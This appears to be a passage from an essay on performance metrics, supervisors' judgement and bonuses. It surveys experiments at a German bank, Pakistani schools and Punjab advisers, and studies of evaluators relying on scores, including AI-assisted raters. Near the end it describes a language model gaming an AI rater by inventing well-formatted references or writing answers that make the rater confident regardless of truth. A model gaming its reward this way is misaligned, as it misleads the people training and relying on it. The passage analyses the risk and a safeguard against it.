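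This counts against the common explanation that workers take offence at being monitored and stop returning favours. The fallback doesn't explain the lasting effect well either, because nobody could fall back on enforceable pay once it was gone. The principals may have learned a habit of offering low wages. A principal who wanted to pay no more than necessary would offer a wage of 77 with the largest fine, or −3 with the largest bonus, which would cover the rest. Someone used to such wages might find it hard to start offering 300 in the hope of a favour in return.

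Lower wages would also explain why the effect is large between lasting partners. In a repeated game, the next wage can depend on how the principal judges the last round's effort, so the wage can partly serve as a promised bonus. A principal who has become used to paying only what is necessary has less to offer as a reward. If this is right, a firm that drops a bad metric could recover its workers' goodwill by paying more. Higher pay would help much less if the workers' response to wages had changed instead. The evidence is weaker because the principals chose the wages themselves. Randomly assigned wages would give a cleaner estimate of how agents respond.

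In both experiments, the principals changed their behaviour more than the agents did. Fehr's principals gave smaller bonuses for the same effort, and Gächter's offered lower wages, while the agents kept responding to pay in much the same way.

### Short games with students

Players in these games had little to gain from future rounds. An 80% chance of another round works like a discount rate of 25% a round, and a 50% chance works like a rate of 100%. An employer who pays monthly bonuses and discounts the future at 8% a year has a monthly rate of well under 1%, so promises that collapse in the laboratory might hold for years in such a firm. The experiments can therefore show that patience matters, but not how good a metric has to be before it threatens a real employer's promises. A session of about two hours also can't show whether resentment grows over several years of disappointing bonuses.

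The results between strangers also depend on how many people are fair. A promised bonus worked in Munich because enough students paid it voluntarily, with at most about $10 for each pair to share in a round. The proportion of fair people may be different among managers, or when the bonus is a month's salary. The students also paid bonuses from their own winnings. A supervisor usually hands out the firm's money, so he may find it easier to be generous, but fairness may play no part in the firm's own decisions.

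Fehr and Gächter's subjects could see effort exactly, so a principal who paid too little could not claim to have misjudged the work. Their games also had only one kind of effort. A lazy agent might escape a fine, but the fine couldn't lead him to do the wrong work, as the commission at Sears could. The games therefore lacked the distortion that drives Baker and colleagues' result.

A direct test would need a metric whose response to effort changes from round to round, and a chance of about 93% that each round leads to another. That chance matches a discount rate of 8% and gives games of 13 or 14 rounds on average. With the parameters used earlier, selfish principals should then promise a smaller bonus beside a badly distorted metric (v = 2) and none beside a better one (v = 0.5). If bonuses did not fall beside the better metric, that would be evidence against strategic crowding out even in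 a setting that fits its assumptions.

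## Evidence from firms and schools

A supervisor who pays bonuses with the firm's money has less reason to withhold them than the owner in Baker and colleagues' model, but he may not know his staff's work well, or may reward the wrong things. Field experiments in a German bank, a chain of Pakistani schools and a government department in Punjab show how workers respond when a metric supplements or replaces a supervisor's judgement.

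### Individual profit figures at a German bank

*Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) analysed an experiment that a German retail bank ran in 2003. Each branch had a manager and about eight employees, who sold loans, investment products, savings plans and credit cards. If a branch met its quarterly profit target, the bank paid it a bonus pool, which the manager divided among the staff. The average bonus was about 3.5% of an employee's quarterly salary.

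The managers had no access to figures on who had earned the branch's profit. Some took notes from paper contracts, but this was slow and few did it systematically. The bank's software already recorded each employee's sales, but German law required the bank to get the consent of its works council, which represents employees, before using the records to assess staff. The bank and the council agreed to run a trial first.

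The bank randomly chose 23 branches from groups of similar ones, while more than 250 others kept the old system. From July, managers in the 23 branches could see how much profit each employee had earned. The bank told them to set individual targets and divide the pool according to the results, though they could still consider other things. Employees could also see their own targets and results.

Employees could win business by phoning customers to invite them in. Compared with the other branches, the 23 branches arranged about 10% more of these appointments under the new system, and their total profit rose by about 2%. The table splits the 2% by product, and the last column gives each product's share of profit multiplied by its growth.

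| Product | Share of profit before | Change in profit | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 93% | +0.7% | 0.6 points |
| Investment products | 5% | +18% | 0.9 points |
| Savings plans | 0.7% | +42% | 0.3 points |
| Credit cards | 1.8% | +10% | 0.2 points |

The change in loans is too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for savings plans is very imprecise, and much of it comes from a rush that began in October, after the government proposed abolishing a subsidy for new plans. Employees in the 23 branches took much more advantage of the rush than their colleagues elsewhere. The 2% gain is modest, but it cost the bank almost nothing because the software already existed.

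### A manager with limited time

To explain why the small products gained so much and loans so little, Manthei and Sliwka model a manager who wants to rate people accurately but has limited time to watch them. He knows his impressions are unreliable, so he moves his rating only part of the way from what he expected towards what he saw.

Suppose a manager rates an employee who sells loans, and the error in an hour's observation is as large as the real variation in performance. After he has watched her for t hours, his rating reflects t/(t + 1) of any real change. An extra €100 of profit on loans earns her credit for €50 if he has watched her for one hour, and €75 if he has watched her for three. The fraction t/(t + 1) is the incentive force of his judgement, as a share of what it would be if he knew everything.

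To rate total profit accurately, the rater should spend more time watching the products that affect it most. The table applies the model to two products, one twice as profitable as the other.

| Manager's time per employee | Hours on main product | Hours on minor product | Credit for main product | Credit for minor product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1.67 | 0.33 | 63% | 25% |
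| 1 hour | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Any, with individual figures | – | – | 100% | 100% |

A manager with four hours for each employee gives half credit for the minor product, and a manager with four times as many employees ignores it. Figures for each employee raise credit for both products to 100%, so credit for the minor product rises more. Both increases are larger in large teams. Here the metric increases the incentive force of the manager's judgement, because the manager's main problem was a lack of information.

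The results by branch size fit this. Profit rose by more than 5% in the largest fifth of branches and hardly at all in the smallest fifth. But the larger effect in large branches could also have other explanations. An employee there shares the pool with more people, so without individual figures she gains less from her own effort. Or the managers may have used the time they saved on assessing people to sell more themselves.

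In branches with six employees or fewer, profit from investment products rose by 28% while profit from loans fell by almost 3%. Employees in small branches sell everything, so arranging investments leaves them less time for loans, whereas employees in larger branches tend to specialise. In the model, if two tasks compete strongly for the same hours, effort on the main one can fall even though the reward for it has risen. The model also predicts a small rise in total profit in small branches. The estimate was a fall of 0.5%, but it was too imprecise to count against the model.

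The bank's metric was unusually good because it covered profit on every product, whereas the till at Sears counted only sales that customers had authorised. Manthei and Sliwka warn that giving managers figures for only some products might have caused new distortions. Even with the full figures, managers could not tell whether an investment suited the customer, though the bank did monitor cancellations. The bank extended the system to all its branches and was still using it 14 years later.

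### Delayed sales and missing bonuses

Employees in the 23 branches learned of the new system in May, two months before it started. They immediately arranged about 11% more appointments, but profits did not clearly rise until July, when the individual figures began to count. June appointments also predicted July profits more strongly in these branches than in the others, for every product except savings plans. A bank representative confirmed that employees could influence when a customer bought an investment product. Some of them apparently met customers in June and closed the sale in July.

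Delaying a sale from June to July makes the new system look better without earning the bank anything extra. The statistical evidence that sales were delayed is fairly weak, though, and delays can't explain the whole gain. Profits in the 23 branches did not visibly dip in May and June, and in the last quarter of the year they were still about 2.4% higher than predicted from the other branches' results.

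Manthei and Sliwka had no data on individual bonuses, so we don't know whether the managers started to pay their best sellers more, and therefore can't tell how far the incentive force of their judgement rose. The managers may also have stopped judging and copied the figures. And employees may have worked harder for reasons that had little to do with the bonus, since they had personal targets for the first time and knew their manager could see who was selling least.

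### Principals' ratings and test scores in Pakistan

In the bank, the metric joined a judgement. Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, tested each on its own, in 234 schools belonging to one private chain in Pakistan. They assigned the schools at random to three ways of setting teachers' annual raises:

- every teacher got 5%;
- teachers got between 0% and 10% according to the rating of their manager, usually the principal or vice-principal;
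- teachers got between 0% and 10% according to how far their pupils' test results had improved, compared with pupils who started at the same level.

The second and third groups used the same scale. The top tenth of teachers in each school got 10%, the next three tenths got 7%, most of the rest got 5%, and those at the bottom got 2% or nothing. A principal therefore couldn't rate everyone highly, as American evaluators tend to, and the school couldn't save money by rating everyone poorly. Teachers in all three groups also received information about their performance, so feedback alone can't explain the differences between the groups.

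After a year, pupils' test scores were 0.09 standard deviations higher under both kinds of performance pay than under the flat raise, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gains were at least as large on questions from international tests and earlier years' work, which teachers had no reason to drill. Teachers rated by their principals raised scores by as much as teachers paid for scores, even though the final test also counted towards raises in the test-score group.

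This seems to have happened because the principals cared about test results too. When Brown and Andrabi asked them to rate imaginary teachers, the principals gave pupils' progress about twice as much weight as either attendance or control of the class. But principals could also reward things the tests missed. Teachers they rated came to work about six more days than those on the flat raise, who averaged 145.

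The researchers recorded 6,800 hours of lessons and had trained observers score them. Teachers paid for test scores lectured more, let pupils take part less, and shouted at and punished them more often. Their time spent on test preparation rose, but only from about 8 seconds to 46 seconds in a 20-minute observation. Their overall teaching score fell by 0.07 on a seven-point scale. Teachers whose principals rated them showed no such decline.

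Pupils also answered questions about their love of learning, ethics, curiosity and interest in the wider world, and about whether they liked their school. On the combined index, pupils scored 0.05 standard deviations higher under the principals' ratings than under test-score pay. This difference came from love of learning and from pupils' feelings about their school, including whether they wanted to leave. It is only weakly significant, and neither group differed detectably from the flat-raise group. The harm from test-score pay is therefore less certain than the gain in scores, although the lesson recordings are also evidence of harm.

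These teachers thought the metric was noisier than a supervisor's judgement, the reverse of what the earlier examples assumed. Those whose principals rated them were more likely to say that people who worked harder earned more, and less likely to say that their raise was out of their control. A class's results depend on many things besides the teacher, while a principal can watch her teach.

But some principals judged badly. Brown and Andrabi asked teachers how accurately their principal would rate three of their colleagues. In the fifth of schools where teachers trusted the ratings least, paying teachers by rating had no detectable effect on test scores. In related work that they summarise, male teachers got ratings about 10% higher than women with similar results and classroom behaviour, but only when the ratings affected raises. Monitoring teachers more often made the gap much smaller.

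The principals in this chain were also unusually well placed to judge teachers, because they observed each one about 4.7 times a year, compared with 2.5 in the United States. No school combined the two kinds of pay, so the trial can't show whether adding test scores would have weakened the principals' ratings.

### Bonuses from a phone app

*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2026) reports a trial with government farm advisers in the Pakistani province of Punjab, who visit farmers and run group training sessions. The advisers used a phone app that recorded their location and hours. How their bonuses were set depended on which of 131 sub-districts they worked in. In the first group, a formula set the bonus from the app's data. In the second, the supervisor decided it. In the third, the supervisor also decided, but his own superiors received a monthly report on his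 area. A control group got no bonuses. The formula was a list of thresholds for attendance, visits and similar activities, far simpler than a model that learns how to score workers.

Supervisors with discretion could look at the same data the formula used, so the trial is a good comparison between a metric that sets pay and one that only informs a judgement. An earlier draft, *Incentivizing Frontline Workers and their Supervisors* (2024), gives the results in detail. The figures in the table are increases over the control group.

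| | Formula | Discretion | Discretion with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village visits per month | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Farmer visits per month | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Group training sessions per month | no clear change | no clear change | nearly 2 |
| Minutes per group meeting | 13 | 12 | 14 |

Advisers paid by the formula, which rewarded visits, made the most visits, but many were repeat visits to the same farmers. The researchers also phoned farmers whom the advisers had not chosen. Access to advice improved slightly in both groups with discretion, by 0.06 standard deviations. The formula's effect on access was positive but indistinguishable from zero, so this is only weak evidence that discretion did better.

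Group meetings became longer in all three groups, although the formula did not reward length. A metric that omits part of the job doesn't always reduce effort on that part. An adviser who has travelled to a village to earn a bonus may find it easy to stay and talk.

The training sessions had a different cause. Supervisors schedule them, so no bonus for the advisers who run them could have made up for a supervisor who scheduled none. The monthly report showed superiors how many sessions each supervisor had scheduled, and supervisors who knew this scheduled more.

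Supervisors gave larger bonuses than the formula did, and the department paid for them. The average monthly bonus was about 4,800 rupees under discretion and 5,000 with oversight, compared with 2,600 under the formula. A supervisor who doesn't bear the cost may overrate poor work to avoid conflict, which weakens the incentive.

Supervisors without oversight also paid more to advisers of their own caste. Oversight made caste matter much less, and staff's knowledge and completed training sessions matter more. The 2026 version also reports that oversight improved access to advice and raised yields among marginalised farmers. Bonuses were based on the same kind of judgement in both groups, so this is evidence that a judgement can become more valuable when somebody checks the evaluator.

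Even the bonus set by the metric-based formula depended partly on advisers trusting the department to pay it. In the first half of 2020, advisers in all three groups reported receiving bonuses in only three or four of the six months.

### Discretion in existing bonus plans

In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied a large financial firm that chose its own mix of metrics and judgement. The firm based its branch managers' pay on a balanced scorecard, a set of measures that covers customers and staff as well as finance, and the managers' superiors decided how much each measure counted. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, the study drew its hypotheses about these weights from both economics and psychology.

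The superiors put most of the weight on the financial measures, changed their criteria from quarter to quarter, and neglected some measures that predicted future profits. A branch manager who made her customers happier could have improved her scorecard without much affecting her bonus. So adding good measures to an evaluation does little if the evaluator can ignore them. Branch managers complained of favouritism and of not knowing what would count, and the firm eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based on revenue, which also left out measures such as customer satisfaction.

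Car dealerships usually pay managers by formula and add discretionary bonuses on top. *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 526 department managers at 250 dealerships. Discretionary bonuses were more common where the formula was likely to miss something, such as when a manager invested in the long term or when departments depended heavily on one another. They were also more common where the formula was risky for the manager, either because the target was hard and missing it had serious consequences, or because the business had made a loss.

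A bonus for helping another department rewards work that the formula leaves out, while a bonus that makes up for a missed target weakens the manager's incentive to meet it. The second kind is sensible if the owner can tell bad luck from bad work. Otherwise, it mostly protects the manager from the consequences of her own mistakes.

*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) found that dealerships put more weight on metrics with less risk, less distortion and less room for manipulation. This was true when they decided promotions and autonomy as well as when they set formula bonuses. A better metric may therefore have more influence on rewards that depend on judgement, even when no formula requires it.

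US companies once had a tax reason to prefer metrics, because they could deduct executive pay above $1 million only if it depended on objective goals. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 abolished this deduction. *Redesigning Executive Incentives* (Fox, 2020) finds that companies then used 22.9% more measures based on judgement and gave them 10.4% more weight, so a weight of 20% would rise to about 22%. It also links the spread of these measures to greater effort by chief executives and more innovation. Companies didn't choose the date of the tax change, so it gives a better comparison than a survey. However, these are stated weights, and the effective weights may have changed by more or less.

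### Lincoln Electric and O.M. Scott

Baker and colleagues supported their theory with case studies. The most famous is Lincoln Electric, which drove General Electric out of the arc welder market and left Westinghouse with very little of it. Baker and colleagues argue that Lincoln's piece rates give the company too much to lose by cheating workers on the bonus it sets by judgement.

But Lincoln's piece rates might also have made a good fallback. If the firm had paid only a tiny judged bonus, the same theory could have explained that as the
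result of Lincoln doing well on piece rates alone. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how much Lincoln could earn without its workers' trust. Its workers might also believe in the bonus simply because the firm has paid it for so long.

The same problem arises with O.M. Scott, a lawn-care company that belonged to the conglomerate ITT until a leveraged buyout in 1986. Baker and colleagues expect a division's metrics to become more accurate after it leaves a conglomerate. In their theory, incentives from judgement should then weaken if the firm could do well enough on the better metrics alone, and strengthen otherwise. Either result would fit the theory unless someone had worked out beforehand how well the firm would do on those metrics alone. A leveraged buyout also brings new owners and heavy debt, either of which could change how a firm pays its managers.

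Selection bias further weakens both cases as evidence. Writers on pay study Lincoln because it succeeded. A firm whose good metric had destroyed its workers' faith in bonuses would probably have stopped offering them, and nobody would write a case study about how it combined bonuses with the metric. Baker and colleagues claim only that their cases are "consistent with" the theory.

### What changed in each study

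A metric can change what the evaluator knows, how the firm sets pay, or both. The table sorts the studies accordingly.

| Comparison | Evaluator's information | Pay rule |
|---|---|---|
| German bank, new system and old | Managers gained individual figures | Managers had to set targets and follow results |
| Pakistani schools, ratings and test scores | Much the same | Ratings or test scores set the raise |
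| Punjab, discretion and no bonus | Supervisors gained performance summaries | Supervisors began to award bonuses |
| Punjab, formula and discretion | Much the same | A formula or the supervisor set the bonus |
| US executives, before and after the tax change | No known change | Judged measures gained weight |

The scorecard and dealership studies don't fit in the table, because they mainly describe how firms used the discretion they already had.

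The trials in the schools and in Punjab give fairly clean evidence about pay rules, but no study in this section isolates the effect of information. The bank comes closest, though it introduced targets and instructions at the same time as the figures. It could have separated their effects by giving some managers only the figures, telling those managers' staff that it had done so, and recording every bonus.

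These employers also had little to gain by calling good work poor. The bank paid out a pool, the schools ranked teachers on a fixed scale, and Punjab's supervisors were spending the department's money. So the field evidence is mostly about how well evaluators judge and how much weight their judgement gets. It doesn't test whether a better metric makes workers stop believing their employer's promise to reward good work.

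## What a visible score does to the evaluator's own judgement

After the German bank's branch managers received individual profit figures, they may have kept judging their staff themselves or just copied the figures. If they copied them, the bank could have created the same incentives by basing pay directly on the figures.

Suppose the machinist's supervisor forms his own view of her work, H, then looks at the count, M, and gives a rating between the two:

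J = (1 − k)H + kM.

Here k is the share he copies, and the score, his own view and her rating are all on the same five-point scale. The firm pays her $100 for each rating point. If extra care raises his own view by one point, her rating rises by only 1 − k points, so the care earns her $40 when k is 0.6 and nothing when k is 1.

The other $60 now rewards a higher count. If the firm pays a for each point of the rating and b for each point of the count, her pay varies with

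a(1 − k)H + (b + ak)M.

The supervisor's copying has the same effect as moving money from the judgement to the count. A firm that knew k, the weight of the count in the rating, could move the money back. For example, if it wanted to pay $50 a point for the supervisor's own judgement and $50 a point for the count, and k was 0.5, it could pay $100 a point for the rating and nothing for the count. But if k was 0.8, it would have to pay $250 a point for the rating and charge the worker $150 for each point of the count. Firms also rarely know k, and it probably differs between supervisors.

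If the supervisor stops looking at the valves because he has the count, his own judgement will contain little information about her work. Changing how much weight the count and his judgement each have in her pay won't fix this.

### When copying is right

A supervisor who wants his rating to be accurate should use the count if it is informative. In the earlier one-task example, the error variance was 1 for the count and 4 for the supervisor's view. The most accurate mixture weights them by precision, so k is 0.8 and the rating's error variance falls to 0.8.

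If the firm pays 0.56 on this rating and nothing separately on the count, the machinist gets 0.11 for the supervisor's view and 0.44 for the count. These are the best weights we found earlier, so copying does no harm.

But if the firm has already put a weight of 0.11 on the rating and 0.44 on the count, the supervisor's copying means the metric is counted twice, once directly and once through his rating. The incentive force of his own view falls to 0.02, and the firm gets 52% of the possible gain instead of 56%.

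The loss is larger if the count measures only speed while the supervisor judges both speed and care. The best weights are then 0.27 on his judgement and 0.36 on the count. If he treats the count as a measure of the machinist's whole job and bases 80% of his rating on it, the effective weight on his own view falls from 0.27 to 0.05. The machinist then puts a fifth as much effort into care, and the firm's share of the possible gain falls from 45% to 31%. Without any supervisor, the firm would get 25%.

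### Principals who saw test-score estimates

In 2007, New York City started a pilot that gave some school principals value-added estimates for their teachers, based on pupils' test results. Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues used the pilot to measure how much the estimates changed principals' opinions (*Information and Employee Evaluation*, 2012). All 223 principals in the pilot first rated their teachers on a six-point scale. The city then randomly chose 112 of them to receive the estimates, with margins of error, and asked all the principals to rate their teachers again at the end of the school year.

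Among teachers with the same first rating, those whose estimates were one standard deviation higher got second ratings 0.13 standard deviations higher from principals chosen to receive the reports, and 0.02 higher from the other principals. First ratings mattered much more, since in both groups a teacher whose first rating was one standard deviation higher got a second rating about 0.8 standard deviations higher. About a quarter of the chosen principals never received the reports or said they hadn't examined them, so those who read them probably followed the estimates somewhat more than these averages suggest.

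The principals who got reports also seem to have been selective. They moved their ratings further towards estimates with small margins of error, and less far for teachers they had supervised for longer, as a good statistician would. But only the maths estimates affected their ratings, even though their first ratings had agreed with the estimates in both maths and English. Rockoff and colleagues suggest that principals may have trusted their own observations more in English, or doubted estimates based on an English test held as early as January.

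Giving principals reports of test-score estimates had no detectable effect on how often they visited lessons. The estimated fall was 0.2 visits per teacher, from the usual six or so, but it was imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of one visit. The principals also had only about half a school year to change their habits. There was some reason to think the reports might reduce visits, because before the pilot principals spent less time observing teachers they already knew well, so their effort depended on how much they had left to learn.

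The ratings had no consequences for the teachers, and the city told principals not to use the reports in formal evaluations. Teacher departures give some idea of what happened when a principal's opinion did matter. In schools without reports, a teacher whose first rating was one standard deviation higher was 5 percentage points less likely to leave. In schools with reports, the gap was only 2 points and, unlike in the other schools, a high test-score estimate made a teacher more likely to stay. The difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.12), and the data don't separate dismissals from resignations, so these results only suggest that the metric crowded out principals' judgement.

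### Managers who overruled a hiring test

An evaluator can also give the score too little weight. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

After a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer. This was valuable to firms where the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. But managers often hired an applicant the test rated yellow while a green one was available, or a red one ahead of both. On average, they made 22% of the possible exceptions of this kind.

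Managers who overruled the test one standard deviation more often than colleagues at the same location hired people who stayed for 6% less time. If managers had overruled it only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red one. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, though this estimate is imprecise. Managers who made more exceptions did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers, since their workers produced no more per hour.

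The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes this explanation less likely. They also warn that managers may know more about applicants than a test reveals when hiring for skilled jobs, or for jobs where they work with the people they hire.

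Copying the score does less harm in hiring than in setting bonuses. Applicants' abilities are mostly fixed by the time they apply, so if a hiring manager copies the test, the firm loses only what he knew that the test didn't measure. A supervisor who copies the count when setting a bonus also takes away the machinist's reason to be careful.

### Why better scores can mean less effort

Examining someone's work closely takes effort, and a good score makes that effort seem less necessary. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that has to choose a project with the help of an employee and an AI. The AI finds the best project for the firm with probability E. The employee chooses an effort e, which has disutility e²/2, and finds his own favourite project with probability e.

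The firm's best project is worth 1 to the firm and β to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth 1 to him and α to the firm. If neither he nor the AI finds anything, the firm and the employee get nothing.

If the employee has the final say and discovers nothing himself, he can still expect Eβ from the AI's suggestion, so another unit of effort is worth 1 − Eβ to him. If the AI has the final say, his discovery matters only when the AI has found nothing, so another unit of effort is worth 1 − E. In both cases he works less as the AI gets better. He works harder when he has the final say, because his effort is then less likely to be wasted.

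The table uses their formulas with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

| AI finds the best project | Effort if employee decides | Firm's gain | Effort if AI decides | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 50% of the time | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 80% of the time | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 95% of the time | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An AI that works half the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, even if it costs nothing. With these numbers, the AI has to succeed about 90% of the time before the firm gains from it.

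In this example, the employee's effort responds strongly to the AI, and he wants nearly the same projects as the firm. Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always helps the firm if an employee's effort responds little to it, or if his interests are so far from the firm's that his discoveries aren't worth much to the firm. They also find that a firm may want an AI whose mistakes the employee dislikes, so that he works to avoid relying on it.

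*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) models an evaluator who can either follow the AI or make the effort to find out the right answer for certain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to him and the effort of checking takes away 0.2. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking gets him 0.8 and following gets him 0.75, so he checks everything and is always right. If the AI improves to 85%, he follows it and is right 85% of the time. He is better off, but his answers are less accurate, which leaves an employer who doesn't bear the effort of checking worse off.

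### Recruiters given better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested this by asking 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software engineering job and judge only the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications were based on people who had taken part in an international survey of adult skills, so he could compare the recruiters' decisions with those people's real maths results. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had.

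Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, were more likely to select the candidate the AI recommended, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the results as showing that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. The recruiters with the better AI would have raised their accuracy by more than ten percentage points if they had always followed it.

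The evaluators' accuracy was 74.4%, so they must have overruled a correct AI recommendation in at least 11% of cases. They put in less effort but still trusted their own judgement too much. If the aim was only to pick the best candidates, the employer should have let the AI decide.

Collins also doubts that the one-point difference would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the accuracy. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort, which matter more for incentives. An evaluator who spends less time on the work is less likely to notice an improvement that the score misses, even if his ratings are just as accurate on average.

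### When an evaluator should not know the record

The evaluator may also know something about the person beyond the current work, such as last year's score. Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, compare informed review, in which the evaluator knows the agent's ability, with blind review, in which he doesn't. In both cases he sees an imperfect sign of the work's quality and can't commit in advance to a standard for accepting it. They find that under informed review his standard varies too much with ability, so that he is too strict with agents of low ability.

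An example shows how this weakens incentives. Half of a firm's machinists have excellent records, and 90% of their batches are good. The other half have poor records, and 10% of their batches are good. The supervisor inspects each batch but judges it correctly only 80% of the time. He pays a $400 bonus if he thinks the batch is more likely good than bad.

If the evaluator knows that a machinist's record is excellent, he pays her bonus even after a bad inspection, because there is still a 69% chance that the batch is good. If he knows that her record is poor, he doesn't pay even after a good inspection, because the chance rises to only 31%. Neither machinist can change her bonus by taking more care this month.

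If he doesn't know the record, he starts from an even chance that the batch is good and goes by the inspection. Care that makes a batch 10 percentage points more likely to be good now makes the bonus 6 points more likely, which is worth $24 to either machinist. But he is wrong about 20% of the batches, compared with 10% when he knew the records.

So a firm has to decide whether it wants a rating mainly to identify good work or to encourage it. The conflict disappears if the supervisor's inspections are accurate enough. If they were right 95% of the time, he would follow them whatever the record showed, so hiding the record would make no difference.

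A supervisor who sees this month's count gives the machinist a reason to work faster, because she can still raise it. A supervisor who sees only last year's record may give her no reason to make any effort, because she can no longer change it.

### Showing AI raters the answer or only the evidence

People who rate the output of language models increasingly need help, because the answers are getting longer and harder to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to decide whether an AI's factual claims were true, and gave some of them help from another AI.

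Raters relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and other evidence.

A rater who sees a verdict can choose any k in the formula, including 1, while a rater who sees only evidence has no verdict to copy and has to reach her own. The assistant can still influence her through the evidence it chooses. If it finds three pages that support a false claim and misses the one that refutes it, she may well be wrong. But she might notice that the pages are poor, and she would have less reason to check them if the assistant had already given her a verdict.

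A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing, even though it gives the rater something to check. The machinist's supervisor would have this problem with software that wrote a paragraph about why her valves were bad, and he would learn more from a photograph of the valve.

Over-reliance on a score is easier to study in fact-checking because the claims are true or false. If a rater says which of two poems she prefers, her answer alone doesn't show whether she relied too much on a score. An experimenter could still detect copying by randomly showing raters different scores for the same poems and checking whether their preferences followed the scores.

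### Sending raters only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues also combined human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence, and found that this worked better than using either alone. The simplest version uses the AI's rating when the AI is confident and a person's rating otherwise.

Suppose an AI rates 1,000 claims. It is confident about 700 of them and gets 95% of those right, but it gets only 60% of the other 300 right. People get 85% of the first group right and 75% of the second. The AI alone would rate 845 claims correctly, and people alone would rate 820. If the AI rates the 700 claims it is confident about and people rate the other 300, 890 are rated correctly. People also have 70% fewer claims to rate, so they can spend more time on each.

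Dividing the work this way has better evidence behind it than most remedies for copying, but that evidence is about accuracy, not incentives. Human judgement has no incentive force on the 700 claims that people never see, and the AI is confident but wrong on 35 of them. These errors do little harm if they are random, but if they share a feature, such as an invented but well-formatted reference, a model trained on the ratings is rewarded for inventing references.

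The model might also learn to write answers that make the AI rater confident, whether or not they are true. People would then review fewer of its answers. A developer can limit this by also sending reviewers a random sample of the answers the rater was confident about, without telling them which ones those are.

Former Google DeepMind researchers have since founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, to continue work on combining people and AI in this way.

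### Rating before seeing the score

A firm that wants the supervisor's opinion of the valves could ask for it before he sees the count. If it pays on this first rating, k is zero, and the firm can choose for itself how much weight to give the count. (The opting-out clause described earlier also requires the firm to decide before it sees the count.)

Rockoff and colleagues had all their principals rate teachers before any reports went out, which let them measure how much the reports changed the second ratings. A firm could do this routinely. If one supervisor's second rating always moves most of the way to the count, the firm learns that the second rating adds little to the count and can use the first instead.

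But we can't tell from this study whether rating first makes people more independent, because both groups rated first. The principals may have stuck to their opinions partly because they had already written them down. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask some principals for a rating before the report and others only afterwards.

The order may also affect effort. If the supervisor expects to correct his first rating after seeing the count, he has little reason to make it carefully. He has more reason if the first rating is the one used, but only if he cares whether it is right.

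### Paying raters for checked answers

A developer can make raters care by mixing in some answers whose correct rating it already knows and paying raters a bonus for getting those right.

Suppose a rater reads 100 answers, of which 10 are checks she can't recognise. She can copy a score that is right 85% of the time, or read each answer carefully and be right 95% of the time. She values the effort of careful reading at 10 cents per answer. Each answer has a 10% chance of being a check, and reading improves her chance of getting it right by 10 percentage points. The bonus for each correct check therefore has to be at least $10 to make reading worthwhile. If the score were right only 75% of the time, $5 would be enough. So a more accurate score means raters need a larger bonus to keep reading.

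The developer can reduce the cost by choosing checks that the score often gets wrong. If the score is wrong on half of them, a rater who copies it gets only half right, and a bonus of about $2.20 is enough. The score shouldn't be wrong on all of them, because raters could then earn the bonus by contradicting it.

The evidence for this remedy is thin. Dell'Acqua gave all his recruiters an incentive to choose the best candidates, and those with better AI still put in less effort. That fits the arithmetic above, in which a bonus large enough to motivate effort when the score is poor is too small when the score is good. But because every recruiter had the incentive, the experiment can't show how much it helped. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving hiring managers more feedback on the people they hire, or tying their pay more closely to performance, but did not test either.

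What the bonus rewards matters as much as its size. When an answer has no known correct rating, paying raters to agree with the automated score would reward them for copying it. Paying them to agree with an expert who hasn't seen the score is safer, although they may then try to guess the expert's tastes instead of reporting their own.

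## Training a model on a score learned from human judgements

Raters can judge a language model's answers carefully, without copying any automated score, and still have little influence on the model, because their choices usually affect it only through a reward model's score. Suppose the machinist's firm showed her supervisor 1,000 pairs of valves, recorded which valve he preferred in each pair, built a scanner that imitated his choices, and paid her by the scanner's score. If he cares about hairline cracks but the scanner can't detect them, she earns nothing extra for preventing them.

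### From choices to scores

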